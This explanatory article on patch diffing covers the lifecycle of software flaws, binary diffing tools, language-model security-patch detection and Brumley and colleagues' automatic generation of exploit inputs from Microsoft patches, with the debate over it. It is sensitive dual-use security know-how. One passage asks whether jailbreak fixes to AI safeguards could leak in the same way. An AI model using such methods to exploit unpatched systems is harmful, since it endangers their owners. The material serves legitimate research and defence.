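# Patch diffing: how published fixes become exploits, and whether fixes to AI safeguards leak in the same way

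## What does a security fix give away?

Patch diffing is the practice of comparing software before and after a security fix, or patch, to find what changed and infer which flaw the patch removed. Security researchers, makers of protective software and criminals all do it. A vendor can rarely repair a program on its customers' machines without giving every customer the repaired version, and anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them. A patch therefore protects the customers who install it, but also reveals the flaw that remains on machines without it.

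Many attacks use flaws that vendors have already fixed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are public but patched on only some devices, though it gives no figure.

### The life of a flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, or flaws, since 1988. Its publication *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A vulnerability can come from a programming mistake, a poor configuration, or an unexpected interaction between two systems that each work correctly alone.

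*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes the life of a flaw as a timeline. A programmer introduces the flaw, and attackers may find it and use it quietly. The vendor learns of it, the public learns of it, antivirus companies release signatures (patterns their products use to recognise an attack), and the vendor releases a patch. The flaw remains a threat until the last affected system has installed the patch. Some of these events can happen in a different order. A vendor cannot patch a flaw before learning of it, but attackers can start exploiting it at almost any point, and in most cases nobody can establish whether they did so before the vendor discovered it.

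Those who know of a flaw often agree to an embargo, a period in which they keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo lengthens and as more parties join it. The embargo normally ends when the vendor publishes the patch and an advisory, a public notice that usually gives the flaw's type, severity and CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue.

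A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about before a fix exists, though Bilge and Dumitras use public disclosure as the cutoff instead. An N-day, which some papers call a 1-day, is a flaw that has been disclosed or fixed but remains in some systems. Patch diffing is a way of attacking N-days, because attackers have nothing to compare until they can see a fix.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given system installing it. It can open before the official release, because open-source developers often post repaired code publicly before they ship it. Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch or disclosure to the first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first.

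An attacker who knows about a flaw still has work to do before they can use it. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. Xiao and colleagues count producing a PoC among the hardest steps towards an exploit, because it requires locating the flaw, understanding what triggers it and being able to reach it on demand. An exploit gives the attacker a capability, such as running code or gaining higher privileges on the machine. Weaponization means turning knowledge of a flaw into an exploit that works in real attacks. Usage of these terms varies. One of the field's best-known papers, from 2008, calls any input that violates a stated safety rule an "exploit", so an input that only crashes the program can qualify.

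Publishing an exploit and using it are also separate events. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* treats them independently because attackers can use an exploit they never publish, and researchers can publish one that nobody uses. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that one of their data collectors had logged the publication of exploits as exploitation. This error produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. After correcting it, they examined 3,758 catalogued flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98% of them and a patch for only 15.7%, and they could not find the date on which someone reported the flaw to the vendor for any of them. For most real flaws, outsiders can date only some of the events in Bilge and Dumitras's timeline.

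### A filter that missed backslashes

In July 2006 Microsoft fixed a simple flaw in ASP.NET 2.0, a set of tools for building websites that runs on Microsoft's web server. An ASP.NET site keeps data files, code and compiled components in separate folders that visitors should never be able to read. A small library, Aspnet_filter.dll, checked the address in each incoming request and blocked the request if the address named a protected folder.

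*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a 2008 paper by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, compares this library before and after the patch. The old version filtered addresses written with forward slashes, the normal form on the web, but not those with backslashes, which Windows uses for folders on a disk. The rest of the server evidently accepted either form, since a request with a backslash could pass the filter and still fetch the file. Microsoft's patch finds backslashes in the address and turns them into forward slashes.

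In the comparison, this appeared as one new function and four existing functions that now called it. A reader who had only that result and knew nothing of the flaw could set the rest of the library aside, because the four altered functions show where the old program handled addresses without the new step. The new function leaves any address without a backslash unchanged, so a request that the two versions treat differently must contain one. The surrounding code is meant to recognise protected folders, so the requests that matter are those that name a protected folder using a backslash, which the old filter overlooked.

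Brumley and colleagues observe that a check added by a patch shows where the flaw is and under what conditions an input may exploit it. They built an automatic method on this observation.

It is harder to tell from the code what an attacker would gain. Brumley and colleagues confirmed by hand that their request could read files in the protected folders, and they called the flaw serious because such files often contain passwords and database layouts. Microsoft (2006) described a narrower danger in its advisory MS06-033, because an attacker had to know or guess each file's name. The server did not list the contents of these folders by default, and a separate rule blocked remote requests for most of the file types that ASP.NET projects use, including source code and most configuration files. The loss depended on what each site's owner had stored in these folders, which nobody could learn from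 the patch.

Three public sources described this flaw, and they differed in what a reader could take from them.

| | Microsoft's advisory | NVD's catalogue entry | The patch, as Brumley and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where it is | ASP.NET's checking of addresses; the replaced file | ASP.NET | One new function and its four callers |
| What triggers it | Badly checked addresses; a workaround names the backslash | Unspecified "URL paths" | Backslashes in the address |
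| What an attacker gains | Access to files by name; no ability to run code | Access to protected objects by name | Left for the reader to work out |

*CVE-2006-1300 Detail* (2006), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), did not help identify the trigger. Microsoft's explanation of the cause, a single sentence about improper validation of the address, was hardly more useful. But Microsoft also told customers who could not patch at once that they could use a separate filtering tool, provided its list of forbidden sequences included the backslash. A careful reader could have guessed the trigger from that instruction without opening the patch. The case therefore illustrates well how much an attacker can learn by comparing the patched and unpatched code, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker needed to compare them.

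The repaired library is dated 14 April 2006, and Microsoft released it on 11 July, so at least 88 days passed between what CERT/CC's model calls "fix ready" and "fix deployed". Microsoft had learned of the flaw privately from Urs Eichmann of PRISMA Informatik, and at release it knew of no attacks and no published PoC. Two years later, Brumley and colleagues still knew of no public exploit. A patch that is easy to read does not always lead to a public exploit, although a privately held one would not appear in either account.

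### Existence, location, trigger, gain

The rows of the table are four separate pieces of knowledge, and fixes differ in how many of them they expose.

The existence of a flaw is the hardest detail to hide. Some vendors ship silent patches, which repair a flaw without announcing it, but CERT/CC lists comparing released versions as one way the public finds out about flaws.

A fix usually also reveals where the flaw is, though finding it can take work, because one update may contain many changes and an advisory rarely identifies the one that matters. Speakers at Recon (2025), a reverse-engineering conference, presented an algorithm that links about 70% of the catalogued flaws in Microsoft's operating systems since 2016 to specific changes in program files. A human analyst might be able to match some of the rest.

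How much a reader learns about the trigger depends on the type of repair. If a programmer adds a check, its condition describes the inputs that the old version should have rejected. Other repairs contain no such condition. For example, if an input that is too long overflows a block of memory, the vendor can enlarge the block. The reader can still see which block grew, but the fix contains no check that describes the dangerous inputs. Brumley and colleagues left such repairs outside the scope of their method.

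The gain is the piece that attackers most often still have to work out. Another patch in the 2008 paper, MS07-046, repaired the Windows component that displays graphics and added five checks on the loading of a certain image format. An input that failed any one of these checks triggered the flaw in the old version, but the first input that Brumley and colleagues produced only caused a crash. The patch contained no information about how to take control. To do that, they had to overwrite particular data in memory, whose position depended on how the program happened to be laid out, and they succeeded only by launching the attack repeatedly.

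Customers need to know how bad a flaw is, so vendors' advisories tend to describe its effect and severity but keep its location and trigger vague. An attacker can read the advisory alongside the patch, which reveals more about where the flaw is and how to trigger it.

### Who else reads patches

Many people study patches to protect systems. In *ExploitSpotting*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Oh (2010) explained why the makers of defensive products do so. Intrusion-prevention systems, vulnerability scanners and antivirus programs need signatures. To write one without a PoC, an engineer needs technical details, which vendors usually do not supply. Microsoft had already set up a programme, MAPP, to provide such details, but Oh found that they were often insufficient, so he proposed analysing the patches themselves.

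How much a defender needs to know about a flaw depends on the product. Tenable's *MS06-033* (2006), a check that lets the company's scanner find machines with the backslash flaw, carries the same date as Microsoft's patch. Finding out-of-date machines can take only a version number, and Microsoft printed the new one in its advisory. Recognising an attack in network traffic takes more, because the engineer has to know what the malicious request looks like. Check Point (2006) published a protection notice for the flaw five days after the patch. Its description of the cause repeats Microsoft's wording almost exactly, so the notice is no evidence that the company's engineers had analysed the patch itself.

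Customers need the same knowledge to decide which patches to apply first, because they receive more than they can install at once. Very few of them read the code to find out, so they depend on other people's analysis. Rapid7's *The Hidden Harm of Silent Patches* (2022) says its writer had never seen an administrator reverse-engineer a patch to make that decision, even one with the skill to do it. On this view, only skilled attackers learn what a silent patch fixes. A more recent column in SecurityWeek makes the same complaint and adds that penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, are also left uninformed. Rapid7 sells security products and has an interest in fuller disclosure, and the claim about administrators rests on one writer's experience, but it is plausible because reverse-engineering is slow and new patches keep arriving.

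Researchers also read patches to check whether the repair is complete. CERT/CC gives the job of confirming the fix to whoever reported the flaw to the vendor, often the person who found it. A reviewer of the backslash patch would have checked whether some other spelling of a folder's address still got past the filter. Such a spelling would be a variant, meaning a flaw closely related to one already fixed or the part of it that an incomplete fix left open. An attacker can also read the patch to look for variants, which would work even against customers who had installed the patch.

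Companies that offer AI models also issue fixes. They build safeguards that lead a model to refuse some requests, and they try to block jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to help anyway. Users reach a hosted model through its provider's servers, so the provider can change it without sending anyone a file to compare, but an outsider can repeat an old request and see whether the answer has changed. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and keep the parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, including those of old versions. Can attackers learn from jailbreak fixes, changed refusals and published papers on jailbreaks in the way that they learn from a software patch?

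## How do analysts find the flaw in a patch?

In the backslash case, Brumley and colleagues had only five functions to read. Producing such a short list is hard because most commercial programs ship as executables, which hold machine instructions but not the source code, and a single executable can contain tens of thousands of functions.

Analysts usually first obtain the versions of a file from before and after the patch. They then disassemble both, which turns the machine instructions into a form that people can read. A tool pairs each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and ranks the pairs by how much they differ. Analysts then read the functions that changed, form a hypothesis about the flaw and test it on the old version.

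On Windows, the first steps are more tedious than difficult, because analysts can download older versions of system files from Microsoft's servers. In *Ghidriff*, the pseudonymous researcher clearbluejar lists seven steps, most of which involve loading files into a disassembler such as IDA or Ghidra and exporting the results. After repeating them about 40 times, clearbluejar wrote a tool, also called Ghidriff, that does the same work with one command.

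### Matching functions by their shape

Pairing the functions is harder. Programmers compare versions of source code line by line, but doing the same with executables hides the fix among irrelevant differences. In *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004), the security researcher Thomas Dullien, writing as Halvar Flake, proposed comparing the structure of the two files and ignoring most of their individual instructions.

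The irrelevant differences come from the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. It makes many arbitrary choices, and a small edit can change them throughout the file. Flake explained in the talk accompanying the paper that adding one field to a data structure shifts the fields after it, which alters every instruction that uses them. A few extra lines can lead the compiler to keep values in different registers, the processor's small internal stores. Even functions that nobody edited can compile to different instructions. An earlier tool that compared instructions marked 3–5% of them as changed between two versions of the same program.

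These choices seldom affect a program's logic, so Flake's method is based on the logic. It divides each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute together, and records the jumps between them. The blocks and jumps form the function's control-flow graph. The call graph records which functions call which others. Adding one "if" to the source code changes a control-flow graph, and calling a safer routine in place of an unsafe one changes the call graph.

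Comparing whole graphs exactly would take too long. Flake therefore reduces each function f to a signature of three numbers, s(f) = (α, β, γ), where α is the number of basic blocks, β the number of jumps between them and γ the number of calls to other functions. The tool matches function a in the old file with function b in the new one if s(a) = s(b) and no other function in either file has that signature. Small functions often share a signature, so they go unmatched at first. The tool then takes each matched pair and compares only the functions that pair calls, because a signature is more likely to be unique in a small group. It repeats this step with each new pair until it finds no more matches.

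Suppose an image viewer has seven functions, A to G. The new version also has seven, but the vendor has stripped out their names, so the tool can only number them.

| Old function | Signature | New function | Signature | How the tool matches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 12, 2 | 3 | 9, 12, 2 | Unique in the whole file |
| B, called by A | 14, 20, 2 | 1 | 14, 20, 2 | Unique in the whole file |
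| C, called by A | 11, 15, 2 | 6 | 11, 15, 2 | Unique in the whole file |
| D, called by B | 3, 3, 0 | 5 | 3, 3, 0 | Unique among the functions that B and 1 call |
| E, called by B | 6, 8, 0 | 2 | 6, 8, 0 | Unique among the functions that B and 1 call |
| F, called by C | 3, 3, 0 | 7 | 3, 3, 0 | Unique among the functions that C and 6 call |
| G, called by C | 6, 8, 0 | 4 | 8, 11, 0 | No match |

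The tool matches A, B and C immediately. D and F have the same signature, as do E and G, so it can't match those four yet. It then compares only the functions that B calls. D and E have different signatures, so it matches both. It matches F the same way among the functions that C calls. Only G and 4 remain. Their callers are already matched, so they are probably the same function before and after the patch, with two more blocks and three more jumps in the new version. One added check would produce that difference, because the test splits an existing block in two and a new block handles the inputs that fail. The analyst now has to read one function instead of seven.

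*Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (Dullien and Rolles, 2005) extended the method. Once two functions are matched, its tool looks for further matches among the functions that call them as well as the functions they call, and it accepts the nearest signature when no identical one exists. If the three numbers are treated as coordinates, G is about 3.6 units from function 4 and 5.8 from function 7, so the tool would choose function 4 as G's match from the functions that function 6 calls. The tool then matches blocks within each pair of functions, and instructions within each pair of blocks.

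Dullien and Rolles also designed their tool to match blocks whose instructions a compiler has reordered. It assigns a prime number to each kind of instruction and multiplies together the primes for all the instructions in a block. If "move" is 3, "add" is 5 and "compare" is 7, a block with two moves, an add and a compare gives 3 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 315 in any order. Any other combination gives a different product, because each number has only one prime factorisation. To save time, the tool keeps only the last 64 binary digits of the product, so blocks with different instructions can occasionally get the same value.

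Flake's company, zynamics, sold the method as BinDiff. Google bought the company in 2011 and later made the program open source. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* lists the signature as one of many ways to match functions. BinDiff tries them roughly in order of reliability, starting with identical bytes and moving on to names, graph structure and shared text such as error messages. Near the end it uses the order in which a function makes its calls, and zynamics rates those matches as very poor.

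In *Plugin focus*, Koret describes Diaphora as a free plugin for IDA that he published in 2015. Diaphora also compares pseudo-code, an approximate reconstruction of the source code, and can flag changes that look like security fixes. Ghidriff prints the pseudo-code differences for each changed function, which are much quicker to read than machine instructions when an update has changed 20 functions. The security company Quarkslab built QBinDiff to look for the best overall alignment of the two call graphs. Finding the exact optimum is too hard in practice, so QBinDiff approximates it.

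The length of the list depends on how much the vendor changed. Flake's first tool matched 1,522 of the 2,310 functions in one networking library between two service packs of Windows XP, which left about a third for other methods. Dullien and Rolles compared a library for internet calls before and after a single security patch and found that 8 of its 1,655 functions had changed.

### Reading the change and testing the guess

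BinDiff gives each pair of matched functions a similarity score between 0 and 1. Half of the score comes from a numerical fingerprint of the control-flow graph, and the rest from the proportions of jumps (25%), blocks (15%) and instructions (10%) that were matched. BinDiff then multiplies the result by its confidence in the match. An analyst starts with the pairs that score below 1. A low score means a large change, but not necessarily an important one, since a security fix may add only a single comparison to a long function.

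The manual works through a 2008 Microsoft patch, MS08-063. According to Microsoft's advisory, the flaw was in how Windows file sharing handled specially crafted file names. BinDiff listed three changed functions. Before the patch, one of them subtracted a 16-bit number and then 8 from another value, rounded the result down to a multiple of four, and used it to decide where in a block of memory to copy data. The new version calls a routine that prevents a subtraction from going below zero.

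That suggests that if an attacker could choose both numbers, the old version might copy the data to a place in front of the block. For example, if the numbers are 20 and 30, then 20 − 30 − 8 is −18, which rounds down to −20. The program starts copying 8 bytes further on, so it begins 12 bytes before the block and overwrites whatever is there. The walk-through ends without establishing that an attacker can choose both numbers, and Microsoft expected any exploit to work inconsistently.

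In another case, Flake went on to develop a working exploit and timed the work. In April 2004 Microsoft fixed the Windows library for encrypted connections and said in its advisory that the flaw was in the handling of PCT, an obsolete protocol. The patch changed more than 20 functions, but only one had a name linking it to PCT. The old version of that function took a string, inverted every character and appended the result to the original. The new version limited the combined string to 32 characters. Flake located and understood the flaw in under 30 minutes. After five hours he could redirect the program to an address of his choice, and within ten hours he had a reliable exploit. Finding the flaw took about a twentieth of the total time, which helps to explain why later researchers concentrated on automating the work that follows the comparison.

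Testing on the old version also removes false leads. In an example from Brumley and colleagues, a comparison tool reports "i − 1 > 9" as a new check when the old program already had "i > 10". Both versions treat an input of 12 the same way, so testing it rules out the supposed flaw. Analysts can build a better test for open-source programs. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the whole task to a language-model agent. They compile the Linux kernel as it stood one commit, or recorded change, before the fix, so the two versions differ only by the fix. Their script counts any crash of the old kernel as a success. But a crash can have another cause, so for their main model they also checked by hand that the successful runs had crashed at the right place.

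### What hides the repair

Flake's method avoids most compiler noise, but it can miss a fix that changes only a number. A vendor who allocates more memory, or changes a limit from 256 to 128, may not alter any block, jump or call. Flake acknowledged that his tool would overlook such fixes and judged from experience that they were very rare, though he gave no count. BinDiff still has this limitation because it compares kinds of instruction and ignores the values they work on. A function in which only a number changed can therefore still score 1. An analyst could see the changed number in pseudo-code, but only if they thought to look at that function.

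Compilers can also change the graphs themselves. Many copy the body of a short function into each place that calls it, which removes one function and reshapes several others without any edit to the source. Dullien and Rolles knew of this problem and left it for later work. Another problem is that a disassembler often cannot work out where calls through a table of addresses lead. These calls are common in C++ programs, and they leave gaps in the call graph that matches cannot spread across.

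In the PCT case, Flake found the flaw largely from a function's name. If Microsoft had stripped the names, he would have had to read more than 20 functions. Analysts of stripped files rely on other clues, such as the error messages a function prints or the system routines it calls.

An update may also contain changes unrelated to the flaw. When Microsoft repaired its library for decoding ASN.1, a format for structured data in network traffic, it corrected an integer overflow in the functions that allocate memory. Flake found that the same update also fixed memory leaks, where the program failed to release memory it no longer needed. Both kinds of change appear in the comparison, and an analyst has to understand the code to tell them apart. One file can also contain several security fixes. The eight changed functions in the library for internet calls included new limits on how much data to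 decode and, separately, a limit on a length that the program passed to another routine. An analyst with two advisories and one list of changes has to work out which changes belong to which advisory. The speakers at Recon built their algorithm for this task.

CVE-2023-21768, a flaw in a Windows networking driver, is an easy case. Microsoft changed only one line in the file, which is why clearbluejar calls it a perfect example. A monthly update to the Windows kernel is a larger job because the tool must sort through about 32,000 functions.

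Attempts to automatically separate security fixes from other changes in executables have had mixed results. Li (2025), in *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection*, tested 19 language models for code on 19,448 samples. Models given only a prompt struggled to identify the security patches. After further training on examples, their accuracy was on average 17.3 percentage points higher with pseudo-code than with machine instructions.

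### Fixes in public code

Analysts don't have to do any matching for open-source projects, because developers publish each commit as text that shows the lines they removed and added, usually with a message explaining why. But analysts still have to recognise which commits are security fixes. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) counts more than 1.4 million commits in the Linux kernel, and the kernel's mailing list for catalogued flaws had 9,981 entries at the end of 2025. This suggests that about 0.7% of commits are security fixes, but the estimate is rough because nobody catalogues every fix and one flaw can need several commits.

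An advisory narrows the search considerably, but it often arrives late. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which advisories followed the patch by a median of 25 days. Some fixes never receive one. The developer may have wanted to avoid attention, or may have fixed a crash without realising that an attacker could use it. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu et al., 2025) describes a silent fix for CVE-2024-11680, which developers committed in May 2023, 18 months before the NVD published its entry in November 2024. Most affected systems were still vulnerable, and attackers widely used the flaw to change server settings and install remote-control tools. Han and colleagues blame the silence for the slow uptake of the fix.

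Even with an advisory, the right commit can be hard to identify. Storhaug and colleagues give the example of Pomm, a database library with a flaw that let attackers insert their own commands into a query. The fix escapes quotation marks and backslashes so the database treats them as ordinary text. Another commit in the project also deals with backslashes in data, but in a different component, and doesn't fix the flaw. Someone who saw only the changed lines might choose either commit. To pick the right one, they have to know which component the advisory describes and whether the changed code affects it.

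Without an advisory, a detector must judge each commit on its own. Loose and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets, with more than 180,000 commits, and trained 270 models to separate security fixes from other changes. Models that saw only the commit message did almost as well as models that also saw the code. This is a serious weakness against silent fixes, whose messages may not mention security. Given only the code and limited to 0.5% false alarms, every model missed at least 80% of the fixes. Larger models did better, but even those with 80 billion parameters fell well short. The errors suggest that the models struggled because the evidence that a change repairs a flaw often lies outside the changed lines, as in the Pomm example. But supplying more of the surrounding code did not reliably help.

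### When few commits are fixes

Han and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on PatchDB, a collection of about 12,000 security fixes and 23,000 other commits from 313 open-source projects. They tested each model with the code change alone, with the change plus extra information, and as an agent that could request details over several rounds. The extra information included the flaw's CVE number where one existed, which nearly reveals that the change is a security fix, so those results have little bearing on silent fixes.

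For each model, Han and colleagues report the false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary commits it wrongly flagged) and the precision (the share of flagged commits that were fixes). They also report F1, which combines the precision, P, with the detection rate, R (the share of fixes the model found), as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). OpenAI's GPT-4o, working as an agent, had a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, a precision of 86.15% and an F1 of 55.96%. The last two figures imply that it found about 41% of the fixes.

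A precision of 86% depends on how many of the tested commits were fixes. GPT-4o's figures are consistent with each other only if fixes made up roughly two-thirds of the test. Fixes are far rarer in a real project, so the table applies the measured rates to 10,000 commits of which 100 are security fixes. The table includes PatchFinder, an older tool that Han and colleagues adapted to the task, and the upper limit that Loose and colleagues found for models using only code.

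| Detector | Fixes found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged commits that are fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, code change only | 53 | 2,044 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 41 | 1,426 | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as an agent | 31 | 950 | 3.2% |
| PatchFinder, adapted | 94 | 4,540 | 2.0% |
| Trained models at 0.5% false alarms | At most 20 | About 50 | At most 29% |

A user of the GPT-4o agent would have to examine about 36 flagged commits for each real fix, or about 50 at the Linux kernel's rate of 0.7%. The trained models flag far fewer commits but miss at least four in five fixes. These figures are estimates, because a detector may behave differently on a working project's ordinary commits. On the related task of matching a known flaw to its fix, Storhaug and colleagues found that F1 scores were up to 95% higher in tests with randomly chosen commits than in realistic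 tests.

Missed fixes are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A company that wants to install every security fix in the software it uses cannot rely on a filter that misses most of them. An attacker may need only one flaw that others have not yet patched, and can accept many misses if the list is short enough to check. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and Loose and colleagues trained models of limited size, so newer systems may well do better. To be practical on their own, they would need to raise far fewer false alarms. If 1% of code changes are security fixes, even a detector that found every fix could wrongly flag only about 1% of the other changes if half of its flags were to be right.

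## Can the step from patch to exploit be automated?

Analysts who know which check a patch added still need an input that fails it. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2008, Brumley and colleagues presented a method that constructs such inputs automatically. They applied it to five Microsoft patches and obtained an input for each, usually within a few minutes. They called these inputs exploits, but critics replied that an attacker would need much more than such an input.

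### Stating the problem

Let P be the vulnerable program and P′ the patched one. The method also needs a safety policy, φ, which is a rule that classifies each run of a program as safe or unsafe. A policy might, for example, forbid outside data from overwriting the address to which a function returns. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

The second condition links x to the flaw that the vendor fixed, since an input that is unsafe in both versions triggers a different flaw.

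Brumley and colleagues define an exploit as any input for which the policy returns "unsafe". They chose this broad definition because someone starting from a patch does not yet know what kind of flaw it removed. Looking for an input that takes over the machine is pointless if the flaw can only reveal files. Once the flaw is understood, a narrower policy can describe a particular attack.

The method assumes that an input that fails the new check in P′ will probably be unsafe in P. It looks for such an input, then runs P on it under a monitor to see whether the run violates the policy.

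### Three inputs out of four billion

The paper's worked example is a small program modelled on a real flaw in Internet Explorer. It reads a 32-bit number, from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (2^32 − 1). It adds 2 if the number is even and 3 if it is odd, then resizes a block of memory to the result, s. Sums that reach 2^32 start again from zero, as a car's odometer does. The patch adds a check before the resizing, so the program continues only if s > input.

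| Input | Even or odd | s | Is s > input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Even | 102 | Yes |
| 2^32 − 5 | Odd | 2^32 − 2 | Yes |
| 2^32 − 4 | Even | 2^32 − 2 | Yes |
| 2^32 − 3 | Odd | 0 | No |
| 2^32 − 2 | Even | 0 | No |
| 2^32 − 1 | Odd | 2 | No |

Only the last three inputs fail. In the old program, each of them shrinks the block to 0 or 2 bytes, and later code that expects a larger block may crash or overwrite other memory. Random guessing would hit one of the three about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

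The method calculates them instead. It works out the weakest precondition for failing the check, which is the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees the program will reach the check and fail it. The calculation runs backwards through the program:

1. Immediately before the check, the condition is that "s > input" is false.
2. On the even branch, the previous instruction set s to input + 2. Substituting that for s gives the condition that "(input + 2) mod 2^32 > input" is false.
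3. On the odd branch, the same substitution gives the condition that "(input + 3) mod 2^32 > input" is false.
4. Before the program tests whether the input is even or odd, both possibilities are open. The condition becomes: if the input is even, the condition from the even branch holds, and if it is odd, the condition from the odd branch holds.

The input is the only unknown in the final formula. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then return any one of the three numbers. To get another, the user adds the condition that the answer must differ from the one already found and runs the solver again.

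Real executables need an extra stage because a single machine instruction can have several side effects. An addition, for instance, also sets flags that determine whether a later jump happens. Brumley and colleagues therefore translated each instruction into a simpler language that spells out every effect. Translation errors are easy to make and lead to wrong formulas. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article on later work by Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University, says the team spent almost a year finding bugs in its model of the instructions that shift bits left or right.

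### Which paths the formula covers

The example has two paths to the new check, one for even numbers and one for odd. In a larger program, each branch can double the number of paths, and inputs that fail the check can often reach it along only a few of them. A formula that covers too few paths may miss those, but one that covers too many may be too hard for the solver. Brumley and colleagues tried three approaches.

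The dynamic approach covers a single path. It runs the patched program on an ordinary input that reaches the check, records the instructions that depend on that input, and builds a formula for that path. In the example, an input of 4 would take the even path, and the formula would have one solution, 2^32 − 2. These formulas are small and usually quick to solve. The approach suited the 2006 backslash flaw because most web requests pass through the filter, so a suitable request was easy to find.

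The method fails when no input that follows the recorded path can fail the new check. This happened with a flaw in how Windows handles IGMP, a protocol for managing groups of computers that receive the same network traffic, because earlier steps on the path had already ruled out the dangerous messages. It also happened with a flaw in reading PNG images. That path included calculating a checksum, a number derived from the file's contents and used to detect damage, and no other input that followed the path could satisfy the checksum and still fail the new check.

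The static approach builds a single formula covering every path between the point where the program reads its input and the new check. In the example, the formula covers both branches, so the solver can find all three inputs. The formula's size grows at most with the square of the number of statements, while the number of paths can grow much faster. In one test, the formula covered about 1,408 paths. But the static approach cannot follow a loop indefinitely, and no general rule gives the right number of repetitions. Brumley and colleagues allowed one repetition, so they could miss a flaw that appears only after several.

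The static approach ran out of memory on the IGMP and PNG flaws. It failed on the backslash flaw because the code called parts of the operating system that the researchers had not modelled. They thought leaving those calls out would probably work, but did not test this.

The combined approach follows a recorded run part of the way, then covers every path from there to the check. In the IGMP test, success depended on where it switched. An incoming message passes through a chain of five functions, and the flaw is in the last. When the formula covered every path through the last one or two functions, it contained 496 paths and the solver finished in under 25 seconds. Adding a third function raised the number of paths to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory.

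### Five Microsoft patches

The table gives the shortest total time for each case, including the time an existing tool took to compare the two versions. For the IGMP and PNG flaws, the total is the comparison time plus the paper's figure for the combined approach. Those two totals match the ones in the lecture slides *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation* (Brumley, 2011). The slides give longer times for the other three flaws, including 456 seconds instead of 378 for the slowest.

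| Flaw | What the old version did | Approaches that worked | Total time | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA_SetItem, a Windows function reachable from web pages | Multiplied two numbers without checking for overflow | All three | 378 seconds | Crashed Internet Explorer; control after repeated launches |
| ASP.NET filter | Missed backslashes | Dynamic | 28 seconds | Read protected files |
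| GDI, which displays graphics | Let a number overflow while loading an image | All three | 119 seconds | Caused a crash; control after repeated launches |
| IGMP | Entered an endless loop on invalid options | Combined | 186 seconds | Froze the whole system |
| PNG | Accepted more transparency values than colours | Combined | 131 seconds | Crashed the program; control after repeated launches |

After the comparison, the dynamic approach took less than 12 seconds in each of the three cases where it worked. For DSA_SetItem, the comparison took 372 of the 378 seconds in total. On these patches, constructing the input often took less computer time than finding the changed code.

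The times leave out the work the researchers did to supply a starting input for each recorded run. They used a web page that called the vulnerable function, a request from a server's log, a sample IGMP message from the internet, and an image made in PowerPoint and saved in the right format. The times also cover only the check that turned out to matter. Brumley and colleagues assume that an attacker with many computers could work on all the new checks at once. That assumption makes little difference here, because trying the least-changed functions first would have led to the right check on the first attempt in four cases and on the third for DSA_SetItem.

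The choice of patches is a bigger limitation. Brumley and colleagues do not report how many other patches they tried, so the five successes don't show how often the method works. They also considered only fixes that add a check on the input. The method can fail on a patch that adds several checks. If an input must fail two of them to cause harm in the old program, a formula for one check may yield an input that passes the other and does no harm.

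None of this undermines the paper's title, which claims only that automatic generation is possible. Brumley and colleagues go further in their security advice, arguing that defenders should estimate attackers' abilities cautiously and assume that anyone who has received a patch has an exploit, and proposing changes to how vendors distribute patches. How well the results support this advice depends on what the generated inputs could do.

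### Does a crash count as an exploit?

The criticism began before the conference took place. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from a company that regularly reverse-engineered patches, called the paper overstated because its "exploits" were not working ones. The post divides the job into five steps:

1. Find the relevant differences between the two versions.
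2. Work out which inputs make the new code run and the old code fail.
3. Build a network message or file that reaches the changed function.
4. Use the flaw to run code of the attacker's choice.
5. Adapt the attack to different versions of the target.

According to Errata Security, the paper's method automates only the search for inputs that the old and new code handle differently, which rarely takes an expert more than a couple of minutes. The company says that reaching the patched function is usually the hardest part, and that getting code to run can take several days.

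Gunter Ollmann (2008), in *"Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible" - So say we all*, accepted that automation was technically possible but doubted that it would be reliable or change the threat much. He argued that attackers already employed skilled people who could write dependable exploits fast enough, and that a robust automatic tool would be expensive to build and maintain. He also reported that exploits sold for high prices within hours of a patch and for very little a day or two later. This partly weakens his conclusion, because if buyers pay that much for speed, a working tool that saved even a few hours would be valuable.

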